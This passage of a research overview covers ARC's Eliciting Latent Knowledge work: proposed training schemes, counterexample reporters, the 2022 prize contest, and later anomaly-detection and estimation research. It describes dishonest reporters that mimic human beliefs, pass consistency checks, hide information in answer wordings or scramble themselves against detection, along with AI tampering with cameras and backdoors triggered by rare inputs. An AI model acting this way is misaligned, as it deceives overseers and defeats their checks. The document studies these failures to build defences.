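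The authors call the problem of finding this correspondence "ontology identification". They are very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty it covers, and say it could be 50% or 5%. Much of the rest would come from predictors that do more than inference in an unfamiliar net, such as ones that train smaller models of their own.

### Penalising a complicated reporter

The remaining schemes add a penalty to the reporter's loss, so training minimises

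total(r) = L(r) + λR(r)

Here L(r) is the loss of reporter r on the training questions, R(r) measures some property of how r works, and λ is the penalty's positive weight. If two reporters have the same L, training favors the one with the smaller R.

This depends on perfect labels. The ELK report sets label errors aside because they look easier to handle than a training method that prefers the wrong reporter, not because they are implausible. In an appendix, the authors suggest training an AI critic to point out how a confident label might be wrong and rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. They also note that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, designers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

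The first penalty is on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works. The direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's net, which sounds simpler.

A complexity penalty also explains why the ELK report excludes the reporter that answers "banana" in 2022. That reporter is the direct translator (the honest reporter) plus a rule about the date, so it is always more complicated than the direct translator alone. The human simulator doesn't contain the direct translator, so the same argument can't exclude it.

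The breaker wins by making the predictor larger. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human's net, but the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor's. Here is an invented example. Suppose that people use 10,000 concepts and that the human simulator takes 50 million bits to describe. If the predictor has n nodes, suppose that translating each concept takes n / 10,000,000 bits. The direct translator then takes

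10,000 × n / 10,000,000 = n / 1,000 bits

| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million bits | 50 million bits | Direct translator |
| 50 billion | 50 million bits | 50 million bits | Neither |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion bits | 50 million bits | Human simulator |

The designers could train a separate reporter for each concept. The direct translator for one concept would need only n / 10,000,000 bits, while the human simulator would still need its whole model of human thinking to answer well. In the example, this raises the predictor size at which both need the same number of bits from 50 billion nodes to 500 trillion, but the human simulator still needs fewer bits for predictors larger than that.

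The ELK report gives the example of a predictor that represents the world in low-level physics and a reporter that has to report how many people are in a room. It adds layers between the two descriptions, first rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields, and the translation gets more complicated each time. The breaker doesn't need this steady growth, only for the direct translator to eventually become larger than the human simulator.

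The ELK report admits that this isn't particularly realistic and couldn't continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. If the translator stopped growing before it reached the simulator's size, the penalty would work. But the report argues that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and that existing networks already look complex enough for translation to be quite complex too.

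The ELK report could have strengthened the counterexample by letting the reporter reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, so that the human simulator would need even less computation. It used the version with fewer assumptions, partly because a scheme that only blocked this reuse wouldn't stop the reporter from modelling people by itself.

### The same argument in the Game of Life

The imaginary world based on the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks cells and people think in objects, makes this counterexample nearly exact. Christiano and colleagues compare the programs for the two reporters piece by piece. They assume that it takes little code to calculate the cell counts people see, or to check whether a place contains a given pattern or object. The comparison then comes down to two pieces:

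- The direct translator needs a list of the exact cells that make up each object.
- The human simulator needs the rules by which people expect objects to behave.

People know that a glider has size 5 and moves diagonally, and that areas of random activity produce one on 2% of steps. If the object were instead a moving pattern of a million cells, the human rule could keep the same form with different numbers, but the direct translator would have to specify a million cells. In general, the direct translator's list grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human rules grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator could be the more complicated program.

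The ELK report makes a similar argument about running time. The direct translator has to check every cell of a pattern. The report assumes that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the human simulator's work grows more slowly.

This removes the doubt about the layers of physics, because the rules of the Game of Life don't limit how large an object can be. But a large pattern that repeats a small piece many times may have a short description, so the breaker has to choose objects without that repetition. The breaker also needs the assumption about coarser observations to defeat a penalty on time. The ELK report concludes only that the objects could possibly be large enough.

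### Penalising slow answers

The next scheme penalises computation time, because the human simulator has to reason through the human's net to answer even one question, while the direct translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed. The breaker can respond by enlarging the predictor again. If the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, the direct translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question.

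That would settle the round if the human simulator always took the same amount of time. A simulator that did exact inference in the human's net would, because that net doesn't grow with the predictor. But Christiano and colleagues exclude exact inference as implausible, because it would sometimes mean breaking encryption. Trying every possible 128-bit key, for example, would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

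The breaker therefore has to use the best-effort reporter again, which the builder can try to exploit. To answer hard questions, the human simulator may have to work through problems that the predictor has already solved in its own terms, whereas the direct translator can reuse those solutions. This advantage may grow with the predictor's size, since a larger predictor may solve harder problems.

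The breaker can still argue that the training data may not contain the right kind of hard problem. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both reporters, and then it would favour neither. The builder needs questions that the direct translator can answer quickly and the human simulator can answer only slowly, and for which no other shortcut is even faster.

Nobody has shown how to build such a dataset, but the ELK report can't rule it out and says this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. A judgement of plausibility helped the builder a great deal here, because the scheme would have failed if exact inference had been allowed.

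The builder might not need honesty to be the fastest policy. According to the ELK report, it would be enough for the fastest reporter to contain a direct translator, because there are ideas for extracting one.

### Penalising facts that the predictor works out late

The predictor calculates the predicted video last, and the facts about the diamond should be available earlier, so a reporter that depends on the video is suspect. The next scheme therefore penalises a reporter for all the computation that goes into the values it reads. It also penalises the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

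Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but the human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video because its answer depends on whether a watcher would see the rip.

The breaker responds with a more impatient reporter, which says the diamond is safe as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is. A careful robber might first make the camera show a diamond permanently, then carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. In an example with invented timings, the predictor works out the tampering at step 3, the theft at step 8 and the full video at step 10. The direct translator answers after 8 steps and the original human simulator after 10. The impatient reporter answers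 after 3, because it is already clear that people will never suspect a theft.

Christiano and colleagues explain why training might produce such a reporter. If each further step of the predictor takes a huge amount of computation, even a small chance of stopping early can justify a long search for a reason to stop. But the shortcut also has to save time on the training questions. They don't show that it would, and say only that training can produce the bad reporter if the shortcut ever helps.

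The counterexample also partly helps the builder. The impatient reporter searches for real evidence that the diamond is in the room, as well as evidence about what people will believe, so it must encode some information about direct translation.

### Penalising a reporter that fits many predictors

The direct translator interprets the internals of one particular predictor. It might check for the diamond by comparing nodes 38 and 187, but those nodes could mean something else in another predictor. The human simulator only has to find the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. This suggests penalizing a reporter by log₂ N, where N is the number of predictors with which it gives sensible answers.

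The reason for this penalty is that a reporter that works with very few predictors carries a lot of information about which predictor it belongs to. ARC gives the example of a predictor that takes 1,000 bits to describe and a reporter that works with only eight predictors. Anyone who has the reporter needs just log₂ 8 = 3 more bits to identify the predictor, so the reporter saves 997 bits. A large direct translator might therefore save enough bits to offset its own size.

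The breaker's reporter avoids the new penalty by memorising the predictor. Before answering, it compares a randomly chosen part of the actual predictor with its copy. If they match, it behaves like the human simulator, and otherwise it answers nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so its penalty is log₂ 1 = 0.

It does need extra bits to store the copy. Let S be the size of the human simulator, T the size of the direct translator, and P the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor. If training also penalises complexity, it prefers the cheating reporter when

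S + P < T + log₂ N

where N is now the number of predictors that work with the direct translator. In the invented example with a trillion nodes, S was 50 million and T was 1 billion. The cheating reporter then wins if P is below 950 million, even if the direct translator works with only one predictor.

The round therefore depends on whether a predictor with an enormous number of nodes can have a short description. Christiano and colleagues think it can if the same rules apply everywhere, as they do in the Game of Life. But a good predictor also has to know how the world is arranged at the start, including a great deal about human psychology, and a description of all that can't be short. The authors doubt that this helps the direct translator, because the human simulator describes the human part of the world just as well. They say the question isn't completely settled and see significant promise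 in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is the typical case.

The cheating reporter resembles the one that says "banana", since both have a rule for switching to nonsense. The ELK report excludes only the banana reporter, because its rule adds complexity without any benefit, whereas the cheating reporter's nonsense lowers the penalty. A strange reporter can therefore count as plausible if training gives it an advantage.

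### Comparing answers across inputs

The last scheme is to look for suspicious patterns in a reporter's answers to many inputs. For instance, people might find two nearly identical cases of tampering, only one of which is obvious. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case may be a human simulator.

The ELK report also gives a subtler, numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory. The predictor has learned that X is part of a way to corrupt the camera, so it assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while people assign 1%. Both assign a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. The diamond looks safe if either event happens, so the predictor's probability that it will look safe is about 50%.

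The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe. It treats the two as independent, so the chance of both is about 0.5%. The human simulator also gives a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, but it assigns about 25% each to tampering and a successful defence, because a person would find these explanations about equally likely.

If the two explanations were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. But a person who has one explanation doesn't need the other, so the human simulator's answers imply only about a 0.25% chance of both. The ELK report gives 0.5%, which is right if we count only the cases where the diamond looks safe. With either figure, the human simulator's answers show a strong negative correlation that the direct translator's don't, and the designers can penalise it.

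The ELK report compares this with a result about checking claims by questioning witnesses. A single witness can work out the most convincing answer to each question, but two witnesses who can't communicate have to keep their stories consistent without knowing what the other was asked, which is generally far harder. Similarly, a dishonest reporter might have to consider a huge number of other inputs before each answer, so telling the truth might be less work.

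The breaker describes a reporter that changes its answers to pass the checks. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would reveal it, and adjusts the answers to push those correlations the other way. This works only if such a strategy exists and is less demanding than direct translation.

The authors suspect that some false story always passes the checks. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but people often have several consistent stories and choose between them by other means, such as preferring the simplest.

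It is harder to argue that the cheating reporter would need little computation. The reporter has to know where the human model is wrong, which seems to require running the full predictor on many inputs. The breaker suggests that the reporter could use an intermediate model instead. If the human's net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. Even a million runs of the intermediate model would then process only about 1/500,000 as many nodes as one run of the predictor, and the errors they found in the human model would probably be real.

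The authors call their case against this scheme "very far from watertight", and they think some check may well give the direct translator a large advantage. They have only sketched the cheating strategy, and would want to specify both the strategy and the checks precisely before concluding that the scheme fails. The scheme also has a weakness because people's beliefs contain real mistakes, so a cheating reporter could look more consistent to them than an honest one. The authors have very little idea whether this weakness is fatal.

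### Schemes with no clear counterexample

An appendix describes three further ideas that the authors find more promising. None has a clear counterexample, but all three are less concrete than the schemes above, which makes them harder to attack.

One of them builds on the impatient reporter by having people, with AI help, find the shortcuts and translations that score best under the penalties. If direct translation is among them, people could use it without the shortcuts. This requires imitative generalization to be at least as good as ordinary training at finding these shortcuts and translations.

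Another proposal has the reporter contain a few facts about each concept and infer the rest by finding what is consistent with them. If the predictor models the world in terms of quarks, the reporter might specify only that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and comes from the earth's mantle, then search for an arrangement of quarks that fits. The designers would have to exclude the human simulator from this search, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether there is a simple way to do this.

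The authors are most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose the reporter says a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. An honest reporter might say this because the predictor contains a direct link between the two facts. The human simulator would say it because it looks for stories that people find consistent. The authors admit that they can't yet say exactly what a "reason" is or how training would use one.

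### Which counterexamples are firmest

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals from a later contest by the counterexamples that apply to them, so the strength of each counterexample matters beyond the original schemes. Christiano and colleagues don't rank the counterexamples, but their wording suggests an order.

The ELK report makes its firmest claims about the human operator and the penalty on complexity. It states that with the human operator, no training example favours the direct translator any longer, and it predicts that essentially every version of the penalty will fail. That prediction doesn't depend on the layers of physics being realistic, since the report has other examples of how translation could become complicated.

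The objections to AI-assisted science and imitative generalization are the next strongest. The authors believe that neither scheme would solve ELK even if all its other problems went away, but they base this on what future networks might learn, which nobody knows. The objections to the next two penalties each describe a specific bad reporter, but each depends on a further condition. The objections to the time penalty and the consistency checks are the weakest, and the authors leave open whether a better version of either scheme would work.

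The ELK researchers first thought the core problem was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the end of the report, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of that problem. They no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty, and if there was, they didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that captured it cleanly. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

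The table runs from the firmest counterexample to the weakest.

| Scheme | Counterexample | Judgement of plausibility | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human operator labels their own tricks | The reporter does its best inference in the human's net | Perfect inference is intractable, but best-effort inference is possible | High, with some subtleties left out |
| Penalise complexity | Translation grows with the predictor, while the human simulator stays the same size | Large mismatches could make translation very complex | High for the general argument; the layers of physics are unrealistic |
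| AI assistants improve human science | Gradient descent learns some things more cheaply | Nothing guarantees that science can keep up | "Superficially" plausible and open to refutation |
| People adopt the best predictive model | The best model drops human concepts | Networks may think in alien ways | Possible; familiar concepts are plausible too |
| Penalise reliance on facts computed late | The reporter stops once it knows what people will believe | An early answer can save a lot of computation | Conditional on the shortcut helping in training |
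| Penalise working with many predictors | The reporter memorises the predictor | A huge predictor can have a short description | Sceptical of the scheme, but not completely settled |
| Penalise computation time | Training questions may be easy enough for the human simulator | Exact inference is implausible, but training may not require it | Much more hope for the scheme; a clever dataset might work |
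| Penalise inconsistency across inputs | The reporter learns to pass the checks | A cheap cheating strategy probably exists in some possible worlds | "Very far from watertight" |

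## The prize contest and ARC's later search for exact definitions

Until early 2022, ARC's researchers had mostly judged their schemes against their own counterexamples. They then offered prizes to anyone who could do better, which tested whether outsiders could work to the same standard.

### The rules and the results

ARC offered $5,000 for any training scheme that handled all the counterexamples it had described so far. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a scheme qualified if the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it, even if the scheme didn't solve ELK. A scheme that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if defeating it took a new idea.

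ARC summarised the existing counterexamples as nine features of an imaginary world. For example, translating between the predictor's net and the human's can be arbitrarily complex, and some tampering leaves no trace that any later action could reveal. Entrants had to propose a scheme that would work in this world, or argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to answer that one too.

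ARC also warned entrants that, whatever loss function a scheme used, the breaker would probably imagine a model that deliberately chose its answers to minimise that loss. Entrants had to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the scheme would work even if it did. ARC kept the final decision for itself and admitted that the rules weren't fully precise.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. None won the maximum prize of $50,000. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

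Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the proposals resembled each other more than ARC had expected. This suggests that readers of the ELK report understood the game well enough to arrive at similar ideas. But some successful entrants already had ties to ARC. Beth Barnes, who shared a prize, had worked on imitative generalization with Christiano. Holden Karnofsky's early proposals would have earned $15,000, but ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists him as ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

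The contest was a better test of building proposals than of breaking them. ARC decided which counterexamples defeated each entry, so the results don't show whether other judges would have agreed. ARC reported making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### Rewards that a dishonest reporter can earn

Suppose two situations produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, while the direct translator doesn't. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters if their answers are hard to predict, or if their answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

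The breaker's reporter earns this reward by adding randomness to the human simulator. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, picks one with the probability the person would give it, and answers as if that world were real. It uses the predictor's internal state as the random seed for this choice. Suppose a person would give the diamond a 70% chance of being safe. The reporter could add up all the numbers in the predictor's state and answer "safe" if the last digit of the total is 0 to 6 and "gone" if it is 7 to 9. Small changes in the state would often change the answer, but a person would learn nothing about the diamond from it.

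ARC gave the best of these proposals only an honourable mention. It had already described worlds in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, and in those worlds the randomised version of the simulator is also much simpler and faster than the translator.

Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator from its internal calculations. A reporter that simulates people needs a model of how they think, so another network might be able to use the reporter's calculations to predict other human behaviour, such as how uncertain people would feel. The designers would penalise any reporter whose calculations helped with these predictions.

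Here the breaker's reporter is a scrambled human simulator. Cryptographers study a strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. It rewrites programs so that, given two programs of the same size that compute the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. ARC mentions it as an extreme case and thinks simpler scrambling would defeat these proposals. If unscrambling the reporter is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, the reporter doesn't help the other network, and the penalty can't distinguish it from an honest reporter. Scrambling makes the simulator more complicated, but the result could still be simpler than the direct translator.

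The largest group of prizewinners wanted to make the reporter useful to a second AI. For example, the second AI might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and the designers would reward the reporter for good guesses. Honest answers seem a particularly simple way to convey useful information, but the reporter could also use a code. If each of 20 answers has two natural wordings, the choice of wordings can carry 20 bits of information about anything. ARC thought such opportunities were essentially always available, so a scheme that failed this way earned only an honourable mention.

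Better entries removed spare wording from the reporter's answers and checked that the answers were consistent with each other. The reporter could then encode its message only in facts the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The designers could avoid irrelevant questions, but a similar problem arises wherever a person thinks tampering is possible, because many different accounts of the room would then fit the same video. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always encode information this way efficiently. It called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded prizes to the schemes that forced the breaker to rely on it.

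The prizes therefore depended partly on how much more pessimistic the breaker's assumptions had to become. This gave builders credit for a scheme that still failed, but in fewer worlds. The contest still relied on judgement, though, because ARC had to decide which extra assumptions were substantive.

Another prizewinning idea was to train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. Honesty might be the simplest policy when the predictor is weak, and at each later step, updating an honest reporter might be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC connects this idea with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates.

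The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking gliders and later start tracking individual cells as well. The new method might have very little influence on the predictions at first, but an honest reporter would immediately need a complete translator for it. Adding a human simulator for the new method could be much simpler, and the reporter might then be honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

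### An experiment to reveal tampering

Some earlier proposals relied on the diamond's owner being able to investigate. A second AI might design an experiment to show that the camera footage was false, for instance by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the experiment could itself do the tampering. If the AI can make any room look suspicious, a suspicious result is no evidence that the diamond is missing.

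The builder might reply that exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. The owner could then measure the shortest sequence of actions that makes something look wrong, and distrust the room if that sequence is short.

ARC answers with an example in which an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering leaves a state that takes N steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps, and it takes only 10 steps to expose, so the test works. But an AI that spends 2,200 steps tampering leaves a state that takes 210 steps to expose. That is more than the 200 steps needed to tamper with an untouched room, so the room with the worst tampering no longer looks suspicious. (ARC illustrates the point with 1,100 steps, but by its own formula that state would take only 100 steps to undo.)

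ARC accepts that the proposals might work in practice and does not estimate how likely such failures are. The builder still has the burden of proof, which is hard to meet when the breaker can choose the formula.

### Which counterexamples count

Some of ARC's counterexamples are much stranger than this. In one, an AI calculates a hash, a kind of numerical fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions. It then installs a device that will cut the AI's power if it does anything else. Changing even one action stops the AI before it tampers with anything, so the owner can't expose the plan by looking for a similar plan in which the tampering is visible. ARC calls this an extreme example and suggests a more realistic one, in which a small early change has chaotic effects on what the AI can do later.

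Requiring schemes to be competitive helps ARC avoid relying on cases like the hash. One reader of the ELK report asked for a scheme that solved the problem but was too inefficient. An ARC researcher replied that methods based on AI-assisted science feel as if they would work with enough computation, so ARC had to emphasise their inefficiency to explain its objection, "or else get into increasingly weird counterexamples". The researcher knew of no scheme that solved ELK and whose only flaw was inefficiency, and guessed that allowing a huge slowdown would hardly make the problem easier in the worst case.

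This makes the verdict against AI-assisted science less convincing to anyone who would accept a very expensive safe AI, though the verdict may still be correct.

Another reader argued that one of ARC's conditions made ELK impossible, because no practical method could learn honest translation if it can be arbitrarily complex. The ARC researcher answered that the translator could grow without limit as the predictor grew, but ARC didn't think it could be arbitrarily complex compared with the predictor. For example, a translator that is always 0.1% as complex as its predictor can become enormous and still add little to the resources required. If someone did find an impossible case, the researcher wanted to refine the problem statement rather than quietly ignore the case.

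The same exchange returned to what it means for a model to know something. The ELK report had offered only informal signs of this, and the researcher called it the main way in which ELK itself wasn't well defined. The vagueness was a bigger problem for people trying to prove ELK impossible than for ARC, because impossibility arguments often depended on cases where it was unclear whether the model knew something.

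### Looking for the usual explanation

After the contest, ARC tried to restate the diamond problem without asking what the predictor knows. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the aim is to separate the cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay in the vault from those where it expects someone to fake the video. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, explains the original plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025):

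1. Collect a large and varied set of cases in which nobody could have tampered with the cameras.
2. Find an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond in those cases. It should depend on the diamond really being there.
3. In each new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the video, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

The plan requires a mathematical definition of an explanation. ARC hoped to get one from heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. Filan (2023) discussed this work with Mark Xu, including ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

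The standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If we presume that n and n + 2 are prime independently of each other, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)², or 1 in 190 near a million. The sum of these chances over all numbers grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many twin primes.

New information can overturn an argument like this. The same calculation suggests that n and n + 1 are both prime infinitely often, but one of them is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A formal theory of heuristic arguments would have to specify how to correct an estimate when someone points out a connection it left out.

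ARC's 2024 paper on backdoor defence formally defines a related problem. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The paper models the problem as a game between an attacker who plants a backdoor and a defender who tries to detect it. These roles resemble the breaker and the builder, but exact rules determine who wins. People still have to judge how far results about planted backdoors apply to an AI that becomes deceptive during ordinary training.

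### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi doubted that anomaly detection could avoid the old disputes. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases. Matolcsi couldn't see how to define "the usual reason" so that it included this defence but excluded tampering. Others at ARC expected fewer false alarms than he did, although they agreed that the plan needed a way to handle them.

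ARC's idea for repairing it was that the designers could remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted videos contradict each other. If an AI carries out only half of a plan to fake the video, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree.

Matolcsi's reply is much like a breaker's counterexample. In his scenario, the robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them. If the designers remove half of the AI's actions, the robber gets control of some of the cameras, and the videos disagree even though the AI was honest. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted that this was a weakness and had no solution.

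His biggest worry, described in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), was about what an explanation should leave unexplained. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occurred together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why they did. But if researchers also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data that needs no explanation, they learn nothing about whether the model is pretending. He knew of no good way to decide which facts need explaining.

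Matolcsi also questioned ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical pattern has a reasonably short explanation. The potential exception that worried him most was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. He thought ARC was therefore committed to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation.

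ARC's other planned use for explanations was to estimate the probability of rare disasters. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi recalls Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular huge number, which nobody can yet calculate. Almost any set of test inputs would give those factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate would be too low to reveal the danger. ARC's usual defence was that its estimates only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi never worked out exactly what that meant. If it meant extracting a probability that a scheming model was using in its plans, he thought ARC again faced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

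The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended Matolcsi's posts to its readers. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to him that some of the answers had become much clearer. ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts. It now aimed to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. This made it clearer which facts needed explaining, but it also made explaining computational systems a more ambitious task. The researcher said the new answers were bolder and easier to prove wrong, but didn't claim that ARC had accomplished that task.

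### A definition with one word missing

In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around a more specific goal. Running a network on random inputs and taking the mean gives an estimate of its average output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an algorithm that uses the network's structure should always be able to do at least as well.

This should be most useful for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the whole system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million runs.

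In ARC's formal version, the network receives a context c and a random input x. Let μ(c) be its average output in context c, and σ²(c) the variance. An estimator G receives the network's parameters θ, an explanation π that is not much longer than θ, the context, and a tolerance ε. It has to satisfy

E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E[σ²(c)]

where E is the average over random contexts, and it may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. These are the accuracy and cost of sampling. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator gets the time of about 10,000 runs, and its typical error can be at most about 1% of the standard deviation.

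ARC's first definition didn't include the context, which left a loophole. The explanation could contain the average output, and the estimator could copy it without understanding anything. ARC had in effect found a counterexample to its own definition, and it repaired the definition by adding a random context, so that the estimator has to answer many different questions using one explanation.

The requirement that the estimator be "mechanistic" is still informal. By this ARC means that it should deduce its answer from the network's structure and not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. If someone tests 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, unless the explanation showed why the other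 inputs should behave the same way. This requirement is meant to protect against a model that behaves well only when people are testing it.

ARC considers the statement formal enough to guide research because its researchers have strong opinions about what counts as "mechanistic". They judged failure stories in a similar way in 2021, but the disagreement is now only about that word, and the rest of the statement is exact.

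In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the remaining gaps in its research. ARC had methods that beat sampling for some networks with random parameters. Trained networks have additional structure, and for that part of the work ARC didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Someone might also be able to scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no analysis would reveal its structure, as in the contest's scrambled human simulator. ARC therefore planned to watch each network during training and record structure as it appeared.

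Winer wrote that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Work on the idea was mostly on hold. Some of his colleagues were still optimistic, but he didn't think any of them could explain in detail how it would work.

The new goal made it possible to run a contest without fuzzy judgements. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* announces a 2026 contest in which entrants received the parameters of a random network and had to predict the average activity of its neurons within a fixed computing budget, with results ranked on a leaderboard. By the second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, each network had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Anyone can check who did best, but random networks haven't learned anything that could stay hidden, so the contest leaves out the part of the problem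 that made the 2022 entries hard to judge.

### The forecasts and the outcome

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment scheme with no plausible failure story. The ELK report gave his estimates of a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. By August 2026 ARC still had no such scheme. That doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, because the first two had no deadline and the third implied a 75% chance of no major progress. Whether the change of direction after the contest counts as major progress is also debatable.

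Christiano returned to ARC as executive director that month. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include automatically finding explanations for trained networks and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. The goals differ from those in his earlier forecasts and now have a deadline, so the 10% isn't a direct update of those forecasts. Matolcsi had put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, while acknowledging that this might sound overconfident. He said that others at ARC usually gave 10–20%.

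Christiano's case for the work now depends on two claims: that every computational pattern has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. ARC now treats both as claims to test, though they would have been stated assumptions in the 2021 loop.

So far ARC can't fully explain even the simplest networks it has tried, including one with 432 parameters. Christiano commented that this failure is obvious because ARC has a fairly precise sense of what it means by "explain". He thinks that if the whole approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

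## Whether the test rejects schemes that would work

ARC never found a scheme that passed its test. This may be because alignment is very hard, or because the test is so strict that it also rejects schemes that would work on real AI.

Worst-case analysis can make a good algorithm look useless. The simplex method, which businesses use to plan production and shipping, looks for the best corner of a many-sided shape by moving from one corner to the next. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. In 50 dimensions the cube has 2⁵⁰ corners, or more than 10¹⁵. But the method usually finishes quickly on practical problems, so people kept using it.

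Christiano and colleagues leave open that some of the schemes they reject could work in practice. For example, training a reporter on questions that people can answer confidently may lead it to answer harder questions honestly. They expect that a best guess at a practical approach to ELK would use many of the ideas in their report, and that knowing how each scheme could fail would help experimenters decide what to measure. So a scheme that fails the test may still be worth trying, but researchers may drop it.

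### Turner's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski defended the game in his essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He sees it as a cooperative game in which the breaker guards against accepting a scheme that would fail and the builder guards against rejecting one that would work.

Demski's main example is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Feedback that fits what people are trying to teach also fits the goal of getting good feedback, so an agent that understands the feedback process in detail may try to manipulate it. He thinks readers often mistake this for a prediction that agents will wirehead, when he means only that rewards can't rule it out. If someone proposed a scheme that relied on agents wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

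Alex Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that each time people accept such a story, they assume a speculative danger is real and look only for schemes that avoid it. After several rounds, he argued, they may be exploring a tiny, contorted set of schemes and have lost touch with the actual problem.

Turner's example is a network trained to predict data and imitate people. Its designers then reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. It may have learned about AI training in general, but Turner conjectured that it wouldn't be modelling its own training in detail. If the first updates strengthen a motive based on its concept of a diamond, it will soon get the reward reliably, so later updates will have little to correct. A motive based on the training process might then never develop.

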